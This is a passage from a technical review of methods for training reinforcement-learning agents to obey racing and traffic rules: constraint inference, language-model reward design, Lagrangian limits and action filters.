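The agent may earn as much as it can, provided that no candidate constraint gives it a higher cost than the experts. The method alternates between two steps. It trains a policy to earn a high reward while keeping its cost under the current constraint down to the experts' level. It then picks the constraint that best separates the policies so far, π₁, π₂ and so on, from the experts, which means the one with the largest value of

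Σⱼ [J(πⱼ, c) − J(π_E, c)],

less a term that stabilises the choice. Kim and colleagues prove that if C contains the true constraint, some round produces a constraint with a useful guarantee. A policy trained under it earns at least as much as the experts, and its excess cost under the true rule shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

Suppose a defender earns 9 points by blocking once, 20 by blocking twice, and 3 by moving to the dusty side of the track. The experts always block once. Blocking twice would have earned them more, so this is good evidence that a rule forbids it. They also never move to the dusty side, but they had no reason to, so their driving doesn't show whether that move is legal.

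The method may forbid the dusty side anyway. Many training procedures keep the learner's actions partly random, so it sometimes visits that side, and forbidding it helps the method tell the learner from the experts. Kim and colleagues warn that the learned constraint can then forbid everything the experts didn't do. The mistake does no harm until conditions change. If rain made the dusty side faster, the agent would still avoid it.

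Their remedy is to collect demonstrations from experts with different goals and look for one constraint that all of them obey. An expert who is saving tyres might use the dusty side, which shows that it is legal. Their proof that the constraint can be identified exactly requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, which is 500 for a toy problem with 100 states and 5 actions. It also requires that the rule reduce each expert's reward. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) tries to reduce the number of demonstrations needed by requesting them from the starting points and goals that would lower uncertainty most.

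An action can also be missing from the demonstrations because the demonstrator couldn't perform it. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) studies competent people whose controls allow only slow, segmented movements. A racing agent that reacts faster than the human drivers it learns from could likewise mistake their physical limits for rules.

*Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions* (Zhang, Chiu and Chou, 2025) infers rules between agents, such as how far apart they must stay, assuming that each agent's goal is known. The paper proves that a rule can't be recovered exactly if other constraints are always stricter, because the rule then never affects the demonstrated behaviour. If a kerb already keeps every defender 2.5 metres from the edge of the track, the demonstrations fit a required gap of 1.8 metres and one of 2.2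 metres equally well.

In 2022, these methods still often failed to teach agents a simple rule. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a driving task from recorded motorway traffic in which the agent had to stay at least 20 metres from other cars. The demonstrators were agents trained on that rule, so the researchers could check what the learners had inferred. Learners using four different methods broke the rule in 19% to 41% of test runs, and the method with the fewest violations also earned by far the least reward. In simulated robot tasks, the learners did worse as more of the demonstrations contained violations. This matters for racing because even good drivers sometimes block illegally.

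*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses demonstrations to learn how a robot moves. It then generates small changes to the demonstrations that would have earned more reward, and treats the results as examples of forbidden behaviour. In simulated control tasks, this led to safer behaviour than earlier methods that learn from fixed data. The demonstrators must be nearly optimal, because if a driver simply missed an opportunity, the method would treat taking it as forbidden.

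The 20-metre rule depends only on current positions, but the one-motion rule depends on earlier moves. *ILCL* (2025) learns rules of this second kind as temporal-logic formulas, without a template. A robot arm used one of these formulas to insert a peg into holes at new angles, after up to four hours of further training for each hole.

### Letting a language model write the reward

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, from November 2025, starts with much less data. The language model receives a list of the variables that the game records and a goal in words: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". The system then repeats five steps:

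1. GPT-4o writes ten reward functions, each a weighted sum of simpler terms, and rewrites any whose code fails to run.
2. A filter scores each function by how well it matches earlier preferences between pairs of agents (agreements minus disagreements, divided by the number of pairs) and keeps the best five.
3. Reinforcement learning trains one agent on each of the five.
4. GPT-4.1 compares the five agents in all ten possible pairs, using video and driving data, and a Bradley–Terry model ranks them.
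5. A person comments on the best agent. The comments go into the next prompt, along with that agent's reward function and training record.

After four rounds, the team trained a final agent from scratch for five times as long as the earlier ones. Training of that length takes about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles.

The team ran the full system ten times. It also tested a version that wrote only one reward function per round, and another that replaced the person's comments with a language model's. The final agents all drove the same car on the same track, in four-lap races against 19 built-in drivers. The team compared them with newly trained Sophy agents and with a human player who regularly ranks in the top 5% worldwide.

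| | Full system | One function per round | No human comments | Sophy | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs within the conduct limits | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Runs with a better average finish than Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | – | – |
| Average distance to the first car (best run for the three systems) | 243 m | 269 m | 320 m | 318 m | 549 m |

The system can therefore match or beat an expert-designed reward, although most runs didn't beat it. Human comments affected conduct the most. The filter probably contributed little, because it needed about 100 preferences to predict reliably and had only 30 by the final round.

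The team also compared GPT-4.1's judgements with those of ten people who knew the game. The people agreed with each other on 78.5% of pairs, and the model's choices matched theirs on 74.1%, or 63.0% when it was given only the video. If chance agreement is 50%, the people's agreement gives a kappa of about 0.57, higher than the football referees' 0.213. But the people were choosing the better agent overall, so they could have agreed about speed while disagreeing about conduct.

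The choice of weights mattered a great deal. After the team adjusted the weights, nearly all the generated functions gave rewards that closely tracked those of the best one. The team then retrained agents on two poor functions with adjusted weights. Agents trained on one function improved, while those trained on the other finished higher but had more collisions. The models of late 2026 are well ahead of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and may choose better weights, but agents trained on any model's reward function still need a sound test of conduct.

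### What the conduct limits miss

The conduct limits in the table cap the time an agent spends touching other cars and the time it spends off the course. The team trained five Sophy agents and set each limit at the highest value among them. An agent that exceeded the limits counted as finishing last.

Those five Sophy agents pass by definition, which favours Sophy in the comparison. The limits are also unstable because they come from only five runs. A sixth Sophy run would have a one-in-six chance of exceeding the previous maximum for contact, and the same chance for time off the course. A bigger problem is that the limits only show whether an agent is about as clean as Sophy on these two measures, and Sophy's record on blocking is unknown.

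Neither measure increases when a defender changes direction a second time but the attacker brakes in time to avoid a collision. Neither increases when a defender squeezes a rival off the track without touching it, because only the agent's own time off the course counts. Tsunoda's defence against Norris in Abu Dhabi would have added nothing to either total. A late swerve that causes a hard but brief collision adds a fraction of a second of contact time, less than a long, gentle rub between two cars side by side. Contact time also counts regardless of fault, so an agent's score gets worse when a rival hits it from behind.

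The races gave the agents few chances to block. Each agent started last, so it spent much of the race trying to overtake, and the built-in drivers are too slow to put much pressure on it once it has passed them. The team also kept only the middle half of the 100 races, ranked by performance, which could have excluded some of the worst incidents.

The rewards had the same gap. All 200 functions the full system generated discouraged collisions and leaving the track, but none of the ten most common kinds of term counted blocking moves or measured the room left for a rival. Sophy's reward in this comparison did penalise frequent changes of steering direction, regardless of rivals. Under that penalty, a defender that moves left, waits and then moves right would lose little reward.

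A better evaluation would start the agent just ahead of faster rivals, apply the one-motion and enough-space tests to every race, and count how often a rival brakes hard or leaves the track beside the agent. The next prompt could include these counts to give the language model evidence of blocking when it revises the reward.

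## Training under a limit on violations

With a fixed penalty, the designer has to decide how many points to deduct for each violation. It is often easier to decide how many violations are acceptable. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets this limit, such as one illegal block in every ten races, and the training procedure searches for a penalty that keeps the agent within it.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

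The usual formulation is a constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost to the ordinary reward. Here the cost c is 1 at a step where the violation test detects a new violation and 0 at every other step. Let J_R(π) be the average total reward per race under policy π, and J_C(π) the average number of violations per race. The task is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the limit. The Lagrangian combines the two quantities in one expression, using a multiplier λ that is never negative:

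L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

For a policy within the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals J_R. L falls without bound as λ grows if the policy is over the limit. The policy whose smallest L is largest is therefore the one with the highest J_R within the limit.

For any given λ, the term λd is a constant and doesn't affect which policy is best. What remains is ordinary training with the reward r − λc, in which each violation costs λ points. The procedure alternates between two kinds of update:

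1. Run a batch of races, count the violations per race, and set λ to max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is a step size.
2. Train the policy for a while on r − λc, then go back to step 1.

The multiplier rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under, so the designer also doesn't have to match the penalty to the scale of the reward. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but requires a multiplier ten times as large. The updates can find this new value, but the designer would have to reset a fixed penalty by hand.

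Both updates work with a yes-or-no cost. The update of λ needs only a count of violations, and the policy update can use the score-function identity, which does not require differentiating the verdict. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of that identity for any bounded function of a whole recording, so the test can give its verdict at the end of a straight. Rare violations and missing memory still cause trouble, as they do with a fixed penalty.

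### Four updates by hand

Suppose an illegal block is worth 10 points, d is 0.1 violations per race and η is 10. The agent starts at 0.5 violations per race with λ at 8. After each update, training lowers the violation rate by 0.05 for every point by which λ exceeds 10, or raises it by 0.05 for every point by which λ falls short. The rate can't go below zero. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Update | Violations per race before | New λ | Violations per race after training |
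|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 8 + 10 × 0.4 = 12 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 12 + 10 × 0.3 = 15 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 15 + 10 × 0.05 = 15.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 15.5 − 10 × 0.1 = 14.5 | 0 |

The penalty is high enough after the first update, but the agent takes time to respond, so λ keeps rising until violations drop below the limit. λ then falls slowly. A rate of zero is only 0.1 below the limit, so each update subtracts just 1, and λ needs five more updates to get below 10. During that time the penalty is higher than necessary, which can make an agent timid. Violations then return and exceed the limit again after the eleventh update. The rate then swings between roughly 0 and 0.2 about every nine updates without settling.

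Stooke and colleagues trace the swings to the fact that λ is a running sum of past excesses, so it reacts late. Control engineers call this integral control, and they usually add two faster terms:

λ = max(0, K_P(J_C − d) + K_I·I + K_D·max(0, J_C − J_C,previous)).

I is the running sum, and K_P, K_I and K_D are weights the designer chooses. The K_P term responds to the current excess and the K_D term to a rise since the last update. With K_P set to 10 and no K_D term, the violation rate in the example above drops below the limit after two updates instead of three. From the sixth update onwards, it stays within 0.025 of the limit.

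Stooke and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. The K_P term removed most of the swings. A larger η also removed them, but λ then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward.

*TRIDENT* (2026), which concerns groups of learning agents, rejects multipliers because agents routinely carry out unsafe actions while λ is still oscillating. This is a strong objection for a robot that learns among real pedestrians, but violations during training in a racing simulator hurt nobody. The main risk there is stopping training at a bad point in the oscillation, so the designer should count the saved policy's violations in new races instead of relying on the average over training.

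### Limits compared with weights

In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Roy, Girgis and colleagues make the clearest case for setting limits. They trained a video-game character to reach a goal in an arena while meeting up to three requirements: looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time, and keeping its energy above a minimum 99% of the time. They began with fixed penalties and tried seven sizes for each, from a tenth of the main reward's scale to ten times that scale.

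With only the marker requirement, all seven penalties worked, and several still let the character perform its task well. With two requirements, only 2 of the 49 combinations produced a character that met both and performed well. With all three, none of the 343 combinations did.

Roy and colleagues then replaced the penalties with limits and added two more limits, on time off the ground and on speed. The character could learn to respect each limit separately. Given all five at once, it respected them all but never learned to reach the goal, much as Sophy pulled over when its collision penalties were very large. They solved this by also requiring the character to reach the goal in at least 99% of episodes. While it fell short, the multiplier for that requirement also increased the weight on the ordinary reward for progress. The character then met all the limits and reached the goal.

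That run took 10 million steps, whereas the search through 343 combinations took more than a billion. The method also worked with four limits on a much larger map, after up to 50 million steps. None of the requirements involved another agent, so these results don't show how well limits work when a rival's behaviour affects the number of violations. A racing designer could copy the extra requirement by setting a minimum average finishing position, so that the agent can't comply just by letting everyone past.

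Some limits are impossible to meet. When Roy and colleagues required the character never to touch the ground, the multiplier λ grew until learning collapsed. They prevented the collapse by rescaling the multipliers so that they and the weight on the main reward always added up to 1. This keeps training stable, but the agent still can't meet the limit.

A faulty violation test can create the same problem. If the test wrongly flags a fair defender in 5% of races, that defender can't meet a limit of 0.01, and λ will keep rising as long as the agent drives fairly. Two sound rules can also conflict. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) gives the example of a car that must limit its acceleration and keep a minimum distance from pedestrians. If someone steps out late, braking hard enough to keep that distance breaks the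 limit on acceleration.

### Results on roads and with several agents

In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) applied yes-or-no limits to driving. They trained a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters to plan a car's path in scenes from NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark built from recorded traffic. The main reward covered progress, comfort and similar goals. Three limits required the car to avoid at-fault collisions, stay within the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each at least 99% of the time. The table shows scores between 0 and 1 on scenes not used in training. The overall score for a scene is zero if the car breaks any of the three rules or runs a red light.

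| Training | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Direction | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (starting point) | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.978 | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Fixed weights, tuned by hand | 0.932 | 0.765 | 0.971 | 0.890 | 0.623 |
| Zero reward after any breach | 0.897 | 0.800 | 0.947 | 0.944 | 0.612 |
| Limits, new method | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.989 | 0.796 | 0.774 |
| Limits, older method | 0.986 | 0.891 | 0.994 | 0.721 | 0.737 |

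Both methods that limited violations followed the rules better than the others but made less progress along the route. Neither met all three targets. Training with zero reward after any breach did poorly, even though it matches the benchmark's scoring. A plan that breaks one rule gets the same reward as a plan that breaks three, so partial improvements bring no reward.

Girgis and colleagues also rescale the reward and each cost separately before applying the multipliers. The training procedure compares several plans for the same scene and divides their rewards by the spread within the group. If the program combined the reward and costs before dividing, changing one multiplier would change the spread, and with it the strength of every other term. Rescaling them separately raised the overall score from 0.743 to 0.774.

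Rules that depend on other drivers seem harder to learn. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) reports violations of three UK Highway Code rules during reinforcement learning. The safe following distance rule remained difficult for every training method, partly because the gap also depends on the speed of the car in front. In racing, *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (2026) uses multipliers to limit how fast a car rotates and how far it slides. These limits concern only the car's own stability, not its rivals.

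When several agents learn together, the designer must decide whose violations affect which multiplier. In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each agent has its own multiplier and updates it after every episode. This suits the one-motion rule, which binds only the defender. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) divides one shared cost among agents and over time to train the policies, but updates the multiplier from the undivided total. This could suit a limit on contact between cars if the division assigns blame correctly.

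### A problem that no fixed weighting solves

The violation rate in the worked example could settle because each round of training changed the policy only a little. Suppose instead that training always finds the best policy for the current λ, and that each race offers one chance to gain 10 points by blocking illegally. The best policy then blocks every time if λ is below 10 and never blocks if λ is above 10. At exactly 10, all policies earn the same. With a limit of 0.1 violations per race, the best policy blocks in one race out of ten, but no value of λ makes it better than every other policy.

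*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a clearer example with three places, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ the agent must move to R₁ or R₂, and from either of those it may stay or return to R₀. Its goal is to spend as much time as possible in R₀ while spending at least a third of its time in R₁ and at least a third in R₂. The agent can solve this by tossing a coin to choose between its two options at each step, which leads it to spend a third of its time in each place.

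Suppose the agent earns 1 point for each step in R₀, λ₁ for each step in R₁ and λ₂ for each step in R₂. If both weights are below 1, the best policy spends half its time in R₀, which leaves too little for the other two. If λ₁ is above 1 and larger than λ₂, the agent stays in R₁ forever, and likewise in R₂ when λ₂ is larger. If both weights equal 1, every policy earns the same, including the many that break the requirements. If the weights are equal and above 1, the agent earns the most by never visiting R₀. The alternating procedure therefore keeps switching between policies, none of which is a solution.

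Their remedy uses the switching. The agent observes the multipliers along with its surroundings and learns during training how to act for many values of them. After training, the program keeps updating the multipliers while the agent acts. If the agent has spent too little time in R₁, λ₁ rises until the agent goes there, so the multiplier records the shortfall. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages then meet every requirement with probability one, and that the reward comes close to the best possible. The proof assumes that some policy meets every requirement by some margin. In a simulated task with four regions to visit, the agent met the requirements in all 100 test runs.

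*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also updates a multiplier after training, from one episode to the next. In its navigation tasks with simulated robots, the multiplier peaked within the first three episodes on average and then slowly declined.

This remedy suits patrolling better than fair play, because an agent can treat the limit as an allowance. If a racing agent drove cleanly for several races, its multiplier would fall below 10, and it would then block illegally because the penalty would no longer outweigh the benefit. In a grid world that Girgis and colleagues used for testing, the rate of breaches under the new method rose towards the 1% limit as the multipliers adjusted.

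Setting d to zero removes the allowance for violations, but the excess J_C − d can then never be negative, so every violation raises λ and nothing lowers it. Even a few wrongly flagged violations would keep raising the penalty. A small positive limit avoids this, if the designer accepts that the agent may commit violations up to that limit.

### Average, per-race and worst-case limits

An average of 0.1 violations per race can describe very different agents. Suppose that over 100 races, agent A commits one violation in each of 10 races, and agent B commits all ten of its violations in a single race. In the table, C is the number of violations in one race.

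| Limit | Agent A | Agent B | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average: E[C] ≤ 0.1 | Meets it | Meets it | Minor offences that each do about the same harm |
| Per-race probability: P(C ≥ 1) ≤ 0.05 | Breaks it (10%) | Meets it (1%) | Events where one is already too many, such as a serious collision |
| Worst case: C ≤ 1 in every race | Meets it | Breaks it | Rules that allow one offence but disqualify for a second |

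*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) describes agents trained on a simulated double pendulum with a limit on average violations. The agents put safety first from some starting positions and the task first from others. They met the limit on average, but some runs resembled those of an agent trained without any limit.

Limiting the average number of violations also limits the probability of any violation in a single race. Since C is a whole number, that probability can't exceed the average, so keeping the average below 0.05 also keeps the probability below 0.05. The reverse isn't true, as agent B shows. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) uses this relationship to prove that the best policy under the probability limit gets at least as much reward as the best policy under the stricter average limit.

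To limit the probability of a violation in a race, the designer can set the cost to 1 for a race with any violations and 0 for a clean race, and keep the same alternating procedure. Mestres and colleagues present a method that allows limits of this form. It changes the policy in the direction closest to the reward gradient that still respects the limit. They used it to train a small drone to fly between waypoints without collisions, although the practical version didn't meet every assumption of their proofs.

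The weakness for racing is that only the first violation in a race counts. After one illegal block, the agent can keep blocking for the rest of the race without affecting the total. A designer could add a limit on average violations to discourage this. Very low violation probabilities also take many races to check. An agent that breaks a rule in one race out of 1,000 still has about a 5% chance of driving 3,000 clean races in a row.

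To enforce a worst-case limit, Sootla and colleagues give the agent a budget for violations and include what remains of it in the state. Each violation uses up some of the budget, and once the agent has exceeded it, a large penalty replaces the usual reward at every step. All their test runs with a simple pendulum stayed within budget, but a few runs with more complex robots didn't. The method guarantees the limit only with an infinite penalty, and very large finite ones made training less reliable. It also doesn't prevent violations during training, so a designer who can't accept any has to block forbidden actions before the agent carries them out. No training method can meet a worst-case limit if a rival can cause the violation.

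Each of these limits covers only the conditions in which the agent trained. Suppose 95% of its training rivals are too slow to challenge it, and it blocks illegally once in every race against the other 5%. It averages 0.05 violations per race, which is within a limit of 0.1, but it would break the rule in every race against fast rivals. Girgis and colleagues' new method did worse in new conditions. Its score for avoiding at-fault collisions fell from 0.957 to 0.853 in synthetic scenes that tested whether the car could correct its course. A racing designer can reduce this risk by counting violations per attempted pass instead of per race, and by setting a separate limit, with its own multiplier, for each kind of rival.

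## Removing forbidden actions before the agent acts

Penalties and limits work only after the agent has broken the rule often enough for training to respond. An action filter between the policy and the controls instead checks each action before the car carries it out and stops the forbidden ones. If the check is correct, the agent breaks no rules even in its first training race.

The check is a function φ(s, a) that equals 1 if the filter can verify that action a is legal in state s, and 0 otherwise. Unlike a violation test, it runs before the agent acts, so it needs a model of how the cars will move. It may reject a harmless action that it can't verify, but it must never accept a harmful one.

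### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three ways to use the check. Masking removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses. If π(a | s) is the policy's probability of choosing a, the masked probability is

π_m(a | s) = φ(s, a) π(a | s) / Σ_b φ(s, b) π(b | s),

where the sum runs over all actions b. Forbidden actions get zero, and the others grow in proportion until they add up to 1.

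Replacement lets the policy choose an action and substitutes a legal one if the choice is forbidden. The substitute can be a random legal action or the output of a fail-safe controller, a simple program that always does something safe, such as braking. Projection substitutes the legal action nearest to the forbidden one. This requires a measure of distance between actions, which is easy to define for steering angles but not for a list such as "overtake", "defend" and "wait".

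Suppose a defender can hold its line, move 0.5 metres or move 1.5 metres, and the 1.5-metre move would squeeze the attacker off the track. The table shows how often the defender would carry out each action. The policy's probabilities are invented.

| Action | Policy alone | Masking | Replacement by holding the line | Random replacement | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the line | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
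| Move 0.5 m | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Move 1.5 m (forbidden) | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Projection keeps as much of the block as the rule allows, while the fail-safe controller abandons it.

Masking a list of actions requires checking every one, whereas replacing forbidden actions using a fail-safe controller requires checking only the action the policy chose. Masking is also awkward for continuous controls. Krasowski and colleagues rescale the full range of actions to fit the legal range, which requires both ranges to have the same centre. So if a rival on the right leaves room for only a small move that way, the filter must also forbid large moves to the left.

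### What filtering does to learning

When the filter changes an action, training can credit the reward to either the action the policy chose or the one the car executed. Suppose the policy chooses the 1.5-metre move, the filter keeps the car on its line instead, and the car keeps its place. If training credits the chosen action, the policy will choose the illegal move more often, although the car never made it. Crediting the executed action matches what happened on the track, but it violates some algorithms' assumption that all their data come from the current policy. A third option is to credit the chosen action and subtract a penalty whenever the filter changes it.

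Masking removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses, so the agent always executes the action it chose. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives a theoretical justification for training policies this way.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the filters on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small drone that flies in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms with ten training runs each. All the filtered agents stayed within the safety limits throughout, while unfiltered agents still broke them after their learning had levelled off. On the drone task, replacing forbidden actions with random legal ones earned the highest average reward of the three filters. Subtracting a penalty for each intervention raised the reward further and reduced the number of interventions. With that penalty, filtered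 agents outperformed the average unfiltered agent.

Projection did worse partly because it leaves the system at the edge of what is legal. After a few corrections in a row, hardly any legal actions remained, and small numerical errors sometimes left the optimization problem with no solution. A racing defender under projection would tend to leave exactly one car's width, so a measurement error of a few centimetres could make it break the rule.

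The ranking may not carry over to racing. Neither task involved another agent, and masking did poorly partly because the legal range had to have a certain shape. Masking has no such restriction when the agent chooses from a short list of driving manoeuvres, and it is simple to program in that case.

### Why checking one step ahead fails

A driver has used its one permitted lane change and is closing on a slower car at 5 metres per second. It must keep a certain gap and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. Suppose the filter checks ten times a second whether the next action would break a rule within the next tenth of a second.

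When the car has 0.6 metres to spare beyond the required gap, the filter lets it keep the same speed, because it closes only 0.5 metres before the next check. The car then has 0.1 metres to spare, but even full braking would close another 0.47 metres in the next tenth of a second, so staying in the lane breaks the gap rule. Changing lane breaks the limit on lane changes. The car therefore has no legal action left, even though the filter approved every earlier action.

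The driver had to start braking earlier. Let w be the closing speed, b the braking and x the distance to spare. Braking takes w/b seconds to match the slower car's speed, and the average closing speed during that time is w/2, so the car needs

x ≥ w²/(2b) = 25/12 ≈ 2.1 metres.

The filter should therefore allow an action only if this condition will still be true afterwards. Keeping the same speed uses up 0.5 metres, so the filter must forbid it once x is below about 2.6 metres. Braking is always available from then on. If x′ and w′ are the values after braking for a time Δt, then

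x′ − w′²/(2b) = (x − wΔt + ½bΔt²) − (w − bΔt)²/(2b) = x − w²/(2b).

Full braking leaves the margin unchanged, so a car that meets the condition now and brakes fully will still meet it at every step until the speeds match.

The same reasoning works for any rule. The procedure starts with all the states in which no rule is broken, then removes every state from which no action is certain to lead to a state in the set. Some of the remaining states may have depended on those just removed, so the removal step repeats until it leaves a set, K, that no longer shrinks. If the car starts in K and the filter allows only actions that are certain to lead to a state in K, a lawful action always exists.

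The state has to include the number of lane changes used. A driver with 0.6 metres to spare may be in K if they still have a lane change and the next lane is free, but not if they have already used the lane change. For continuous driving, K is usually too complicated to compute exactly, so designers use a smaller set that they can verify, such as the states that meet the braking condition, or search for a sequence of actions that ends somewhere safe.

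### Giving way at sea

Ships on a collision course have duties much like those of an attacker and a defender. Under the international collision regulations (COLREGs), one vessel may have to "give way" by turning clearly aside while the other "stands on" by keeping its course and speed. In a head-on encounter, both turn right. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2024) enforced these duties by masking the actions of a simulated container ship. The agent chooses from seven accelerations and seven turning rates.

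They wrote the regulations in temporal logic and built a small state machine that tracks which duty applies. The mask depends on its state:

1. With no collision course, all the ordinary actions are legal.
2. If the ship must stand on, the only legal action is to keep course and speed.
3. If it must give way, the program considers each turn in the required direction that changes the heading by at least 20 degrees within 40 seconds. It extends each turn in 40-second segments, for up to 200 seconds. A turn is legal only if some continuation avoids the other vessel and ends with the two no longer on a collision course. The ship must then follow one of the verified continuations.
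4. If the other vessel could reach the ship's path within three minutes by any movement within assumed limits on speed and acceleration, an emergency controller takes over. It steers behind the other vessel, turns 90 degrees or accelerates away, depending on where the other vessel is.

Step 3 is the search for a lawful continuation. Without it, the ship could start a turn that met the 20-degree requirement but left it on course for a collision.

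Krasowski and Althoff trained three agents, with ten copies of each. The first had no reward for following the regulations, the second had such a reward, and the third had both the reward and the filter. They also tested the first two with the filter added after training. The table gives the results in constructed encounters that the agents hadn't met in training. The last column counts every time step in which the ship failed to stand on and every encounter in which it failed to give way properly.

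| Reward for following the rules | Filter in training | Filter in tests | Reached goal | Collided | Violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 |
| Yes | No | No | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 |
| No | No | Yes | 44.0% | 0% | 0 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 47.6% | 0% | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 86.3% | 0% | 0 |

The reward alone barely reduced the violations. The filter eliminated them, and agents trained with it reached the goal about four percentage points less often. Adding the filter after training nearly halved the success rate, probably because it forced the ships into situations they had rarely met in training.

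Adding the filter late reduced the agents' success rate much less in 49 encounters built from recorded traffic off the US coast. The two agents reached the goal in 78.3% and 82.4% of runs with the filter, compared with 83.1% and 84.7% without it. Those encounters were easier, and the agents broke fewer rules in them even without the filter.

The proof covers the duties to give way and stand on, but it doesn't guarantee that the ship avoids collisions in an emergency. The regulations don't define the manoeuvre that minimises risk, so there was no precise requirement to prove. The ship had no collisions in the experiments, where the other vessels followed fixed paths and didn't react to it.

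### Letting the policy steer an optimiser

A policy can also choose a goal for a planner and leave the controls to it. In the system of Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, in *A Hierarchical Approach for Strategic Motion Planning in Autonomous Racing*, a learned policy picks a sideways position n_ref and a speed v_ref. An optimiser then plans the next five seconds by minimising, in essence,

Σ_k [w_n(n_k − n_ref)² + w_v(v_k − v_ref)²] + a cost for abrupt control,

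where n_k and v_k are the planned position and speed at step k, and w_n and w_v are weights. The plan must respect constraints on the edges of the track, the grip of the tyres and the space around other cars. Instead of correcting one action, the optimiser finds a whole path that comes as close as it can to what the policy asked for.

The constraints differ for the two cars. The follower assumes that the leader will hold its speed. The leader assumes that the follower will brake as hard as it can, so it must leave at least enough room for that braking to prevent a collision. In simulated one-minute races, the combined system earned more reward than either the optimiser with fixed settings or a policy that controlled the car directly. The direct policy still crashed, and it learned to drive slowly and concentrate on blocking.

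The combined system also learned to block faster rivals, and its constraints don't limit how often it does so. They allow a late swerve as long as an emergency stop would prevent a collision with the car behind. This leaves far less room than the FIA's rules require. A designer could add the one-motion rule by restricting n_ref after the first block.

Safety in this system is also approximate. The optimiser may exceed some limits, for a large penalty, so that it always returns a plan. The plan should end in a state where the car can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still, but Reiter and colleagues accept any speed up to a limit if the car is pointing along the track. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee safety, though it worked well in practice.

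### Repairing a plan that breaks a rule

If a planner produces an illegal path, a program may be able to keep most of it. In *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024) look for the "time-to-comply", the last moment before the violation when the path can still be changed to obey the rules. In the braking example, a driver with 10 metres to spare would break the gap rule after 2 seconds. The time-to-comply is (10 − 2.1)/5, or about 1.6 seconds, so the repair would follow the original plan until then and brake.

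Their program handles road rules written in temporal logic, which usually offer several ways to comply. For one car that was about to cross a stop line without stopping, it worked as follows:

1. A monitor found that the plan would first break the rule after 3 seconds.
2. A logic solver picked the part of the rule that seemed easiest to satisfy. That part depended on the past, so no manoeuvre could change it, and the solver moved on to staying behind the line.
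3. The program tested full braking and full acceleration, and found that braking could start as late as 2.4 seconds into the plan.
4. It worked out which positions the car could lawfully reach from there and optimised a path through them.
5. It checked the repaired path against the rule before returning it.

If no repair works, the car needs a fail-safe plan or one that breaks the rule as little as possible.

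Lin and colleagues compared repair with two planners that replan from scratch, using 150 recorded traffic scenarios. For a rule about giving way at junctions, repair succeeded 75% of the time and the other planners about a third of the time. In one such scenario, repair took 193 milliseconds, while the others took 1.8 and 2.4 seconds. Part of the difference in success rates arose because one of the other planners used a crude outline of the area where paths cross, which often left it no room to plan in. Repair still failed in a quarter of cases, so a car that relies on it will regularly need its fallback at busy junctions.

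Intervening as late as possible preserves the original plan, but it can require braking at full force. That is lawful, but the driver behind might prefer earlier, gentler braking. A designer who cares about this can require the system to intervene by a set margin before the last possible moment.

### What the guarantee depends on

A filter enforces the designer's rule even where the rule is wrong. Under the Block test, for example, a weaving attacker could make the filter forbid a fair defender from driving straight.

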